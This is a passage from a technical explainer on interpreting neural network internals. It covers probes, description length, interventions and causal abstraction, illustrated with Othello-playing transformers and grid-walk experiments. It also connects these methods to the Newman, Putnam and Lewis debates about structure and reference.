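where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe learns it early and the later blocks cost little. If the probe has to memorize, every block is expensive. The other method charges for the probe's weights directly, and it gave similar results.

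Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The description lengths were 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones, so the real labels were much easier to learn. At that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, and description length did so for none. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. At ELMo's next layer, in a different set of sentences, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the description lengths of the real labels were 192 and 294 kilobits. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses this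 kind of probing.

Description length does not account for how easily a fact can be read from the input. On the five-position line, a probe on the two raw counts would encode the positions in almost no bits, so researchers need to compute the length for the raw input as well.

### Why activations cannot contain more than the input

All these remedies assume that a probe should be prevented from learning too much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject that assumption. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations R contain about a fact T, then the quantity of interest is the mutual information I(T; R), and any probe gives a lower bound on it:

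I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H_q(T | R) is the average surprisal the probe assigns to the true label. A better probe lowers it and gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe reads out linguistic structure or just learns the task, and Pimentel and colleagues answer that the two do not differ in terms of information.

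Let T be the fact, S the input sentence, and R the activations the network computes from S. Processing cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, S can in principle be worked out from R, and by the same rule I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). The activations then contain exactly as much information about the fact as the sentence does, so measuring that information cannot show what the network has learned.

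The proof assumes that each input produces unique activations. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible activations, though they set aside that computers store numbers with limited precision. A state that separated only the two ends of the line from the middle would violate the assumption. Without uniqueness, the activations can contain less information than the input, but not more.

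A place name determines its coordinates, apart from duplicates such as the 31 Washington Counties that Gurnee and Tegmark found in the United States. By the theorem, the name therefore already contains all the information about the place's location, and an untrained network would do as well as Llama-2 if the probe could memorize every place's coordinates. The theorem leaves out how easily a probe can use the activations. Llama-2's activations are arranged so that a simple probe, fitted on some names, can locate others. Pimentel and colleagues call this property ease of extraction. They think it is what researchers should try to measure, and they knew of almost no attempt to define it rigorously. Description length, published the same year, is one candidate definition.

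"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared BERT, a language model from Google, with static embeddings in eleven languages. Before probing, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and the best probe on static embeddings reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and on grammatical relations between words in all of them, but by 12% at most.

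Pimentel and colleagues also object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, so a measure that penalizes memorization may be measuring the wrong thing. They propose subtracting the information in a simplified version of the activations, such as the identity of the word. *Probing Classifiers* reports that later work found the two approaches almost equivalent in theory and experiments. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to describe what a probe measures, and much less about which networks do well.

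A network may not use a property even if a probe can easily extract it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. *Probing Classifiers* describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where a property never varied, so it was no help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

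### What a failed probe shows

A low score shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, could not extract this description of the fact from this layer and token. Researchers have often taken it to mean that the network doesn't represent the fact. If the activations are unique to each input and the input determines the fact, the theorem rules out the strongest version of that claim, that the information is missing.

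A probe's results depend on how much data it is trained on. In six of the eleven languages, probes on BERT did slightly worse than probes on static embeddings, although in theory BERT's activations contain all the information in the word's identity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the relation from a limited number of examples.

A linear probe can also fail because the network encodes the fact nonlinearly. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs that embeddings represent longitude this way. One possible reason is that longitude is circular. Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, are neighbors, but their longitudes are at opposite ends of the scale from −180° to 180°. No weighted sum can be accurate for both if their activations are similar. The choice of token can matter as well.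 Gurnee and Tegmark got noticeably better scores for headlines by reading the activations at a period added to the end.

A probe for New York City coordinates failed on the largest Llama-2 model, scoring 0.359, and the nonlinear probe did worse. Probes of the same design succeeded on world places with the same network, so the probe's form and the choice of token probably don't explain the failure. The most likely explanation is that the model never learned where most of these rather obscure places are. Running a second probe that is known to work, on the same activations and with the same number of examples, takes little extra work and makes a failure more informative.

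A probe can also stop working when the prompt changes, even if the activations still encode the fact. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave language models a random walk over a grid of squares named after fruits, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of a given one. Some prompts also included worked examples from other grids. The models' answers improved with more examples, but a probe that predicted which squares were adjacent scored about equally well with any number of examples, as long as the researchers trained and tested it on the same number. Probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, because the information had moved to different directions in the activations. Anyone who tested only the old probe would have wrongly concluded that the models no longer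 represented the grid.

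## Changing an internal state and watching the output

In Matsutani and colleagues' fruit-grid experiment, the probe did about as well when the models answered badly as when they answered well. So a good probe score can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations partway through the computation and check whether the output changes to match the new state. They call such a change an intervention.

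### How information can be readable but unused

Each layer receives the previous layer's activations only through its own weights, so anything those weights multiply by 0 has no effect on it. In a real network, the part with no effect is usually a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations. A state of 768 numbers can have many directions that later layers hardly respond to, and training does not specifically push the network to remove them.

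### Erasing, adding and swapping

Researchers mostly use three kinds of edit. For the first two, let h be the activations and w a direction of length 1, so h·w is the amount of w in the state.

Erasing a direction sets that amount to its average m for every input:

h′ = h − (h·w − m)w

If the network stores the walker's position along w, every state now reads as position 3. A network that uses the position should then start predicting R at position 5 and L at position 1, where those moves are illegal. One erasure is rarely enough, because the network may store the same fact along several directions. Matsutani and colleagues therefore erased what their probe found, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this for 20 rounds. Any damage to a network tends to make its answers worse, so for comparison they also erased the same number of random directions, matching the size of the change.

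Adding a direction, often called steering, pushes the state one way by a chosen amount α:

h′ = h + αw

With α = 2, a state for position 3 would become a state for position 5.

Researchers can change an internal state without a probe by running the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copying activations from the source run into the same layer of the base run. They call this an interchange intervention.

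### A swap on the five-position line

In one example, the base is R L R R, which ends at 3, and the source is R R R R, which ends at 5. Both lists have four moves and end in R, so the swap can't succeed just by changing the length or the last move. Replacing the activations for the last move of R L R R with those of R R R R should make a network that uses the position allow only L or staying put.

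The result of the swap depends on the layer. At the input the swap does nothing, because the last move is the same in both lists. At the final layer it always succeeds, whatever the network has learned, because the prediction depends only on the swapped activation. Only swaps at the layers in between are informative, and even then later layers may recover the 3 from the activations of the earlier moves, which the swap did not change.

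Atticus Geiger and colleagues built a general method on such swaps, called causal abstraction. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, such as "keep the position, then list the legal moves", and proposes a translation that pairs each variable with some part of the network's state. The translation is good to the extent that swapping the part has the same effect as swapping the variable. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures this over many pairs of inputs:

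IIA = (pairs where the edited network and the edited algorithm give the same output) / (all pairs)

This score needs a baseline too. If the five positions are equally common, the base and the source allow the same moves in 11 pairs out of 25, so an edit that did nothing would score 44%. Counting only the pairs where the legal moves should change lowers this baseline to 0. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the network distinguishes 2, 3 and 4, which allow the same moves. To test whether it does, we could replace 3 with 4 and then let the network read one more R, after which another R should be illegal. This works best on a network that carries a single state from move to move, since a transformer can look back at the whole list of moves.

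Researchers seldom know in advance which part of the state to swap. Distributed alignment search, also from Geiger and colleagues, learns it. For a single direction u of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·u)u

This replaces the base state's component along u with the source state's and leaves everything orthogonal to u unchanged. Training adjusts u, with the network's weights fixed, so that the edited network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible. If a variable needs several directions, the search learns several orthogonal ones and adds up the changes. Accuracy should be measured on new pairs, because the search fitted u to the old ones. The search must also be limited to simple maps of this kind between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, because under mild assumptions unrestricted maps can provably always be made to fit.

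### The Othello board

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A move can affect discs far from the one just placed, so working out the position from a list of moves takes calculation.

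Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network received only the names of squares, such as A4, and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a copy trained without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games.

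They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, they picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different state there. The adjustment works like ordinary training with the roles reversed. The probe's weights stay fixed, and the activations x move in small steps that reduce the probe's error L measured against the altered board:

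x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

α is the step size. They repeated the edit at five successive layers because later layers also use earlier activations that the edit didn't change. In one example they show, the layer after a single edit changed the disc back to its old color.

They scored each edit by taking as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then adding the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves missed. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors, and an average of 0.12 errors means about six wrong moves per hundred positions. The table also includes results from later edits in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). The "unedited" column compares the untouched network's predictions with the altered board.

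| Edit | Source | Errors, unedited | Errors, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one square, reachable board | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one square, unreachable board | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip one disc by adding a direction | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove one disc by adding a direction | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip one disc, second half of the game | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |

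No legal sequence of moves can produce the unreachable boards, so they can't have appeared in the network's training. Its predictions still fit these boards, which is hard to explain by memorized games.

In the same experiment, the edited activations represent a board that differs from the one in the game, and the network's predictions follow the edited board. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the network uses the state, but not that the state is correct. A network that misplaced the same disc in every game would respond to edits just as well. Checking correctness requires comparing unedited states with the simulator's record, as with the probes.

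### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had failed because of how the board was described. When they relabeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black, white or empty.

If "mine" is +1 and "theirs" is −1, and Black to move is +1 and White to move is −1, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. A nonlinear probe can compute that product and a weighted sum can't, which explains the gap between the nonlinear and linear probes. The nonlinear probe had made up for a mismatch between the researchers' categories, black and white, and the network's, "mine" and "theirs".

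With the better description, Nanda and colleagues needed only a much simpler edit. They added the probe's "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer, and the errors fell as far as with the earlier method. They also found a direction for "this disc has just been flipped". Subtracting it for a flipped disc lowered the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a real but weaker effect. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that linear probes also work on a network with only one layer (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023).

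From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests the network doesn't always need the board to find them. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. But edits to the internal board still changed the predictions in the second half of the game, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut. This is a reason to run edits on every kind of case that matters, since a state that drives the output in one part of a game may affect it less in another.

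### Seven models and many small rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, and models trained from scratch made an illegal move in 2.8% to 5.5% of those tests.

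They looked for a linear map W that turns one model's activations F₁ into another's F₂, by making ‖WF₁ − F₂‖ as small as possible, rather than probing for the board. In one version, the search had no matched pairs of game positions to learn from. They report that the models achieve up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. The similarities they list between pairs of models range from 69.2% to 97.2%, but these are cosine similarities, which measure how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, not accuracies.

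Yuan and Søgaard consider their results considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes, but that seems too generous. The models in the similarity comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of their top moves in the random games were illegal. The comparison also mostly used the last layer, where activations are closest to the predicted moves, so some of the similarity may come from similar predictions rather than similar board representations. And since Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit any activations, their results don't show whether the models use a board representation.

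Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked instead at how the original kind of network uses the board to choose its moves. They fitted a decision tree to each of its neurons, the individual units within a layer. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, here up to four, such as whether a square is empty or whether the last move was A4. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, while replacing them with their average activations lowered it sharply.

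Singh and colleagues also checked the rules one by one. A move can be legal because of a diagonal or because of a row, so they switched off the neurons whose rules mentioned one particular line and compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where another line did. Outside the center of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases where the neurons' own line made it legal, and in 7.9% of cases where another line did. The neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but about two-thirds of the moves that depended on the neurons' own line kept at least a tenth of their original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

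So the network does represent the board, but much of what it does with that representation looks like a collection of local rules. The earlier result still holds if a "world model" only has to represent the current state. The evidence is weaker if it must also include the rules of the game, because a collection of special cases can match Othello's rules on random games and still miss other cases. Looking for those cases requires testing the network's behavior on new tasks.

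### How edits mislead

An edit can push activations outside the range that the network ever produces. Suppose an activation normally lies between 5 and 9. Setting it to 0 may disrupt later layers because they have never received a 0, so replacing it with the average, 7, is safer. Adding a direction has the same problem if α is too large, since the edited state could correspond to position 12 on a line that has no position 12. Swapping is less risky because the source activations come from a real input, but a partial swap can still combine two parts that never occur together.

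Edits can also change more than researchers intend. Suppose a state consists of the two numbers x + n and n, where x is the walker's position and n is the number of moves so far. A probe can read x perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction turns the state into x + n + 1 and n − 1, which raises the position by 2 and lowers the move count by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead would raise the position by 1 and leave the move count unchanged. A good direction for reading a fact may thus be a poor one for changing it. The Othello scores partly guard against side effects because they count every legal and illegal move, so an edit that disturbed other discs would usually raise the error.

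A subtler failure occurs when the effect goes through an unrelated path. Suppose a state is (a, b), where a equals the position but later layers ignore it, and b is 0 on every real input although later layers would react if it changed. Swapping along the direction that mixes a and b equally, with a source that ends at 5 and a base that ends at 3, changes the base state from (3, 0) to (4, 1). The output changes because b is no longer 0, and it changes more when the two positions are further apart, so the network appears to use the position when it doesn't. Swapping a alone has no effect because later layers ignore it, and swapping b alone has none because b is 0 in both runs. Distributed alignment search can make this error because its training rewards any direction that produces the right output. One check is to split the direction into the part that the next layer's weights respond to and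 the part they ignore, and to swap each separately.

In networks that build on their own predictions, the effect of an edit can also fade. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, edited networks that predict the frames of a game one after another. In one case, swapping in the activations that the network computes from the real frame raised its accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight frames later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit. The swap improved the average result over the next eight frames in all nine combinations of network and game. They also tried ten editing methods that had to estimate the right change without seeing the real frame. Most had little effect, and some did harm. The swaps had shown that the edited activations mattered, so these failures were due to the methods. A failed edit is therefore rather weak evidence that a network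 doesn't use a state.

### States that models encode but hardly use

That caution applies to *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which tracked when information became readable from a model's internal states during training and when the model used it. The study used Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many points in training, and tested six sizes at eight points each on four kinds of controlled question. At every size, probes could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99) by step 1,000 of 143,000. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output rose from 0.524, barely better than guessing, to 0.909.

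Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was indistinguishable from random. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it pushed the answer the right way, but this effect disappeared by step 16,000. We would expect about two of the 48 comparisons to differ from random by chance.

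The paper's subtitle says that representations "become readable before they become causal", but the experiment hardly ever found them becoming causal. The measurements were also coarse. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016 on the answer score, while the noise in the two largest models was about 0.03. Xun notes that stronger edits did no better, and limits the claim to this kind of steering. But the edit used a reading direction at a single layer, and Othello edits needed several layers to work. The largest model also gives good final answers, so information about the right answer must reach its output somehow. Xun's results are therefore good evidence that a probe's direction can be useless for steering, but much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information at all.

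A similar gap appears when a model builds its representation from the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can read it but it plays no causal role in the response, and "deployable" if it does. The researchers used a task from Park and colleagues' *ICLR* (2025), giving models random walks over grids of unrelated words, much like the fruit grids. With enough text, words next to each other on the grid get similar activations.

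Lepori and colleagues tested four open-weight models on walks through a grid of words. When the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a neighboring word. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came before the answer, even though their activations reflected the grid at least as well. In a second task, the models had to infer a rule from examples, such as "move two squares down", and apply it to a new word. They got about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid. Some got more than 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so trouble learning the rule can't fully explain the errors. Closed reasoning models had some success on this task but were still unreliable.

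Poor answers are only indirect evidence about whether a model uses the grid, because it might use the grid and fail for another reason. Matsutani and colleagues tested use more directly by erasing the grid directions. This lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing random directions did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples from other grids. The examples also shifted the models' attention from the instructions toward the walk. They therefore seem to make the models rely more on a grid they had already encoded, although Matsutani and colleagues describe that use as still partial and attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts, such as eliminating candidate answers. The comparison with random directions also doesn't show whether erasing other task-relevant information would have done as much damage.

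## When a match proves nothing because the translation is too free

A swap can show whether a network uses a piece of information, but the test depends on a translation between activations and variables. If the translation is allowed to be complicated enough, a researcher may find a match in any network, even one that has learned nothing.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind swaps, with the aim of keeping researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks. The theory lets a translation mix a layer's activations together as long as it is invertible, which means that it turns each state into one new list of numbers that can be turned back into the same state. The researcher makes the swap in the translated lists and then translates the result back into activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues,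 2025) proves that requiring invertibility protects against very little, even though an invertible translation loses no information.

### Why a free translation always fits

Their theorem says that if the translation may be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Someone could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of each length.
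2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is practically certain for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others. Language models can in theory fail this for some words, but they rarely seem to in practice.
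4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one place to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answers when nobody edits it.

None of these requires the network to work anything like the algorithm.

The five-position line shows how the proof works. Suppose a network reads a list of moves and outputs only whether R is legal next. One algorithm stores the walker's position. Another stores the number of Rs, counts the Ls from the input, and calculates the position from the two counts. A swap ought to show which algorithm the network uses. With R L R R as the base and R R R R as the source, the position algorithm ends at 5, where R is illegal. The counting algorithm combines four Rs from the source with one L from the base, so it ends at 4, where R is legal.

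A free translation can match either of them:

1. Number all the lists of moves, and translate the activations for list n into a code that repeats n in every entry. Any single entry then identifies the whole list, so it also fixes the value of every variable that an algorithm could compute from the list.
2. Make the swap. If the base is list 40 and the source is list 41, copying the first entry gives the code 41, 40, 40 and so on. No list has this code, so the translation can still send it to any activations that no list produces.
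3. Work out what the algorithm would answer. The first entry gives the variable's value in the source, and the other entries identify the base.
4. Send the code back to activations that make the network give that answer. The third assumption says that such activations exist, and there are uncountably many of them, because a small enough change leaves the answer the same. There are only countably many codes to place, so each can have activations of its own and the translation stays invertible.

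The translation matches the position algorithm by sending the swapped code to activations that produce "illegal", and the counting algorithm by sending the same code to activations that produce "legal". The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The translation is in effect a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to represent each list differently and have some state that produces each answer.

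The second assumption matters most here. Suppose a network kept only the position, so that R R R and R L R R R, which both end at 4, produced identical activations. Swapping in either one would then have the same effect. Under the counting algorithm, however, the effects must differ, because with a base that has no Ls, swapping in a count of three Rs gives 4 and swapping in a count of four gives 5. No translation could match that network to the counting algorithm. The theorem therefore applies to networks that keep every detail of their input, which transformers nearly always do.

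### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The proof shows that a translation exists, but not that training can find it. To see how hard it is to find one, Sutter and colleagues trained translations of different complexity. The simplest used the activations as they are. Linear ones rotated them, as in distributed alignment search. The most complex were invertible neural networks of adjustable size.

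On one task, a small network received four groups of four numbers and was trained to detect whether the first two groups matched if and only if the last two did. After training, it was right more than 99% of the time. Under linear translations, the match with an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell substantially at the third layer, as Geiger's group had found before. Under non-linear translations, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. With the most complex translation, interchange-intervention accuracy was over 80% even on a network with random weights.

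The other main experiment used language models from the Pythia family. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with one giving something to the other, whose name the model must predict. The algorithm stores only whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet a non-linear translation matched the algorithm to randomly initialized models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy.

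The 410-million-weight model began to get the task right at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer translation matched it almost perfectly at every point, even before any training, so that match is not evidence about the model. Translations with one or two layers reached a perfect match only as training went on, and linear ones came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. The complexity needed for a good match therefore fell as the model learned, which is evidence about the model.

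Failure to find a match is also weak evidence. For an algorithm that copies the first group of numbers, accuracy on the matching task stayed around 50%, about what guessing gives. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the translation's limited capacity, since it could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but 1.28 million with at most 55%. They also found no translation in one of five separately trained copies of the 410-million-weight model, even though that copy had learned the task, and they suspect that they trained the translation poorly.

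### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers encountered this problem almost a century earlier. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. Someone who hears notes of different pitches may infer that their causes can be ordered by some property, but not what that property is.

The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this amounts to knowing almost nothing. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a set of dots, one for each person, with lines joining the dots of people who know each other. But given enough objects, some relation will arrange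 them into any structure we choose. So knowing that some relation gives the world structure W tells us only how many things the world contains.

Suppose a network has five internal states. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair them with the five positions on the line. If "next to" can mean any relation, every pairing makes the states a copy of the line, because we can define "next to" by the order the pairing produces. Any network with five states would then have the structure of the line.

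Newman argued that requiring a real relation instead of just a list of pairs does not help. He gave the example of four events named a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links a to each of the others. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links the same pairs. Requiring an "important" relation would rule this out, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only what they link, and he thought it absurd to make importance a basic quality of the world. He concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as events being next to each other in space and time.

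Most readers have thought Russell conceded the point, but Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell's position, arguing that the triviality charge doesn't show claims about structure are uninformative.

Researchers who study a network have the sort of relation that Newman asked for. They know what R is, because they feed it into the network, and they can record which state follows. The more of this the pairing must respect, the fewer pairings are left:

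| What the pairing must respect | Pairings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 |
| Which moves are legal in each state | 6 |
| Which states are one move apart, if L and R may be exchanged | 2 |
| Where R leads and where L leads | 1 |

If we know only which moves are legal in each state, we can identify both end states, but the three middle states remain interchangeable, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible pairings. If we know only which states are one move apart, an end state must be paired with 1 or 5, and that choice determines the rest. This leaves two pairings, the correct one and its mirror image, in which the state for 2 is paired with 4. If we also know which moves are L and which are R, only the correct pairing remains.

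However, a single surviving pairing doesn't show that the network represents the position. The count assumes that all lists ending at the same position share one state. If every list has its own state, a translation can be a lookup table that gives the right position for each state. Such a table respects every move, and it works just as well on an untrained network.

### Putnam on cats and cherries

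From 1976 on, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language. In the version that PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* calls the easiest, "cat" applies to cats*, which might be cherries, instead of to cats. The construction reshuffles all the objects in the world one for one, giving each a replacement. Each name then refers to its usual bearer's replacement, and each general term applies to the replacements of its usual instances. "Felix is a cat" then means that Felix's replacement is among the replacements of cats, which is true exactly when Felix is a cat. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so the truth of our sentences can't settle what our words refer to.

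On the line, "2" could stand for position 4 and "4" for position 2. The sentence "R leads from 2 to 3" would stay true because "R leads to" would also change its meaning and apply to the step from position 4 to position 3. The sentence can be kept true in this way under all 120 pairings of numerals with positions, since Putnam reinterprets the relation along with the numerals.

Putnam's other argument starts from an ideal theory, one that is consistent and fits every observation we could make. Theorems of logic guarantee that such a theory has a model, a collection of objects of which it is true, and that if the world is infinite, the model can have as many objects as the world does. If we pair the model's objects one for one with the things in the world, the theory is true of the world too. So it seems that an ideal theory could not be false. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges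 to Metaphysical Realism*, states the resulting challenge that anyone who thinks it could be false must say what makes one model the "intended" one, beyond meeting every constraint we can conceive of.

One obvious answer is that causation fixes what a word refers to, since we use the word "cat" because of cats and not because of cherries. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". The claim "causation fixes reference" is one more sentence of the theory, and a reshuffle of what words refer to can reinterpret "causation" too. Many philosophers think this reply begs the question, because the proposal was that causation itself fixes reference, not a sentence about causation. Putnam didn't believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. He thought the argument exposed a mistake in the realist picture of how words relate to the world.

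### Lewis on natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) by restricting what words can refer to. Lewis treated properties as classes, so any collection of things, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property. He held that only a small minority of these properties are natural, meaning that they reflect real similarities between things. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, he took this distinction as more or less basic. On his view, the right interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making its sentences true and assigning natural properties to its words.

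Cherries are about as natural a kind as cats, so requiring natural meanings helps only if the requirement applies to all the words together. The reshuffle that turns "cat" into a word for cherries will probably make "chases" apply to an arbitrary assortment of pairs. *Lewis on magnetism* explains that the restriction is supposed to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true, so that even an ideal theory can be mistaken. Lewis also denied that he was adding more theory, since the interpretation must be natural whether or not the theory includes a sentence requiring this.

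This proposal is close to one that Newman had called absurd, and it remains disputed. Williams (2005) argues that it isn't ad hoc but has severe limitations. The proposal also leaves open how to weigh naturalness against truth. Sutter and colleagues face the same question about the complexity and accuracy of translations, which they call the non-linear representation dilemma. If translations must be linear, researchers may miss what a network stores in other ways, but if they can be non-linear, there is no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

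### Where the two problems differ

Putnam's argument concerns all language at once, including the words used to state a constraint. If a researcher restricts a search program to linear translations, it will try only those, however anyone interprets the word "linear". Someone could extend Putnam's doubt to the researcher's own words, but it would then apply equally to every thermometer reading, so it would not be a special problem for networks.

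The technical problem also differs from the philosophical one in the evidence available. Newman was writing about events that nobody perceives. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change the parts of a neural network with perfect precision, which they can't do with brains or economies. Putnam's reshuffle changes no truth values, so no observation could reveal it, but two translations that agree on the training examples can disagree on a new one. Experiments can therefore settle much of the technical problem even if the philosophical one has no solution.

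### Which limits on the translation are justified

Requiring the translation to be linear blocks the proof, because a linear translation cannot hold an arbitrary table of answers. The justification for this requirement is the linear representation hypothesis, an empirical bet that networks store facts along directions in their activations. The "mine" and "theirs" representation in the Othello network fits the hypothesis well. The hypothesis also makes practical sense because a network's layers mostly begin by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can immediately use a fact stored along a direction. Sutter and colleagues cite work against it that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, though, so swapping two directions together can still handle it.

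Sutter and colleagues also tested linear translations on networks whose algorithm they knew. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store the steps of the first formula in particular units, and another to store the steps of the second. Linear translations matched each network perfectly to its own formula but scored only about 75% and 65% on the other formula, where an edit that did nothing would score about 50%. Non-linear translations matched both networks almost perfectly to both formulas. The linear results are good evidence that linear translations can reject a wrong algorithm. They are weaker evidence that linear translations will find the right one in an ordinary network, because the training put each step in its own block of 12 units, where a linear translation could easily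 find it.

Requiring the translation to be simple is a more flexible limit. As with probes, a small translation can't store many answers, so a good match must depend partly on the network. But simplicity depends on the vocabulary, as it did when a linear probe could read the walker's position but not the distance to the nearest end. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case how complex a translation to allow. Reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity, as they did for the Pythia model, avoids choosing a single cutoff.

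Success in new cases is the best-justified requirement, because it is part of what tracking a fact means. It also revealed a flaw in the perfect scores on random, untrained language models, which came from a test that used new sentences but the same names as in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex translations failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear translations still matched perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well.

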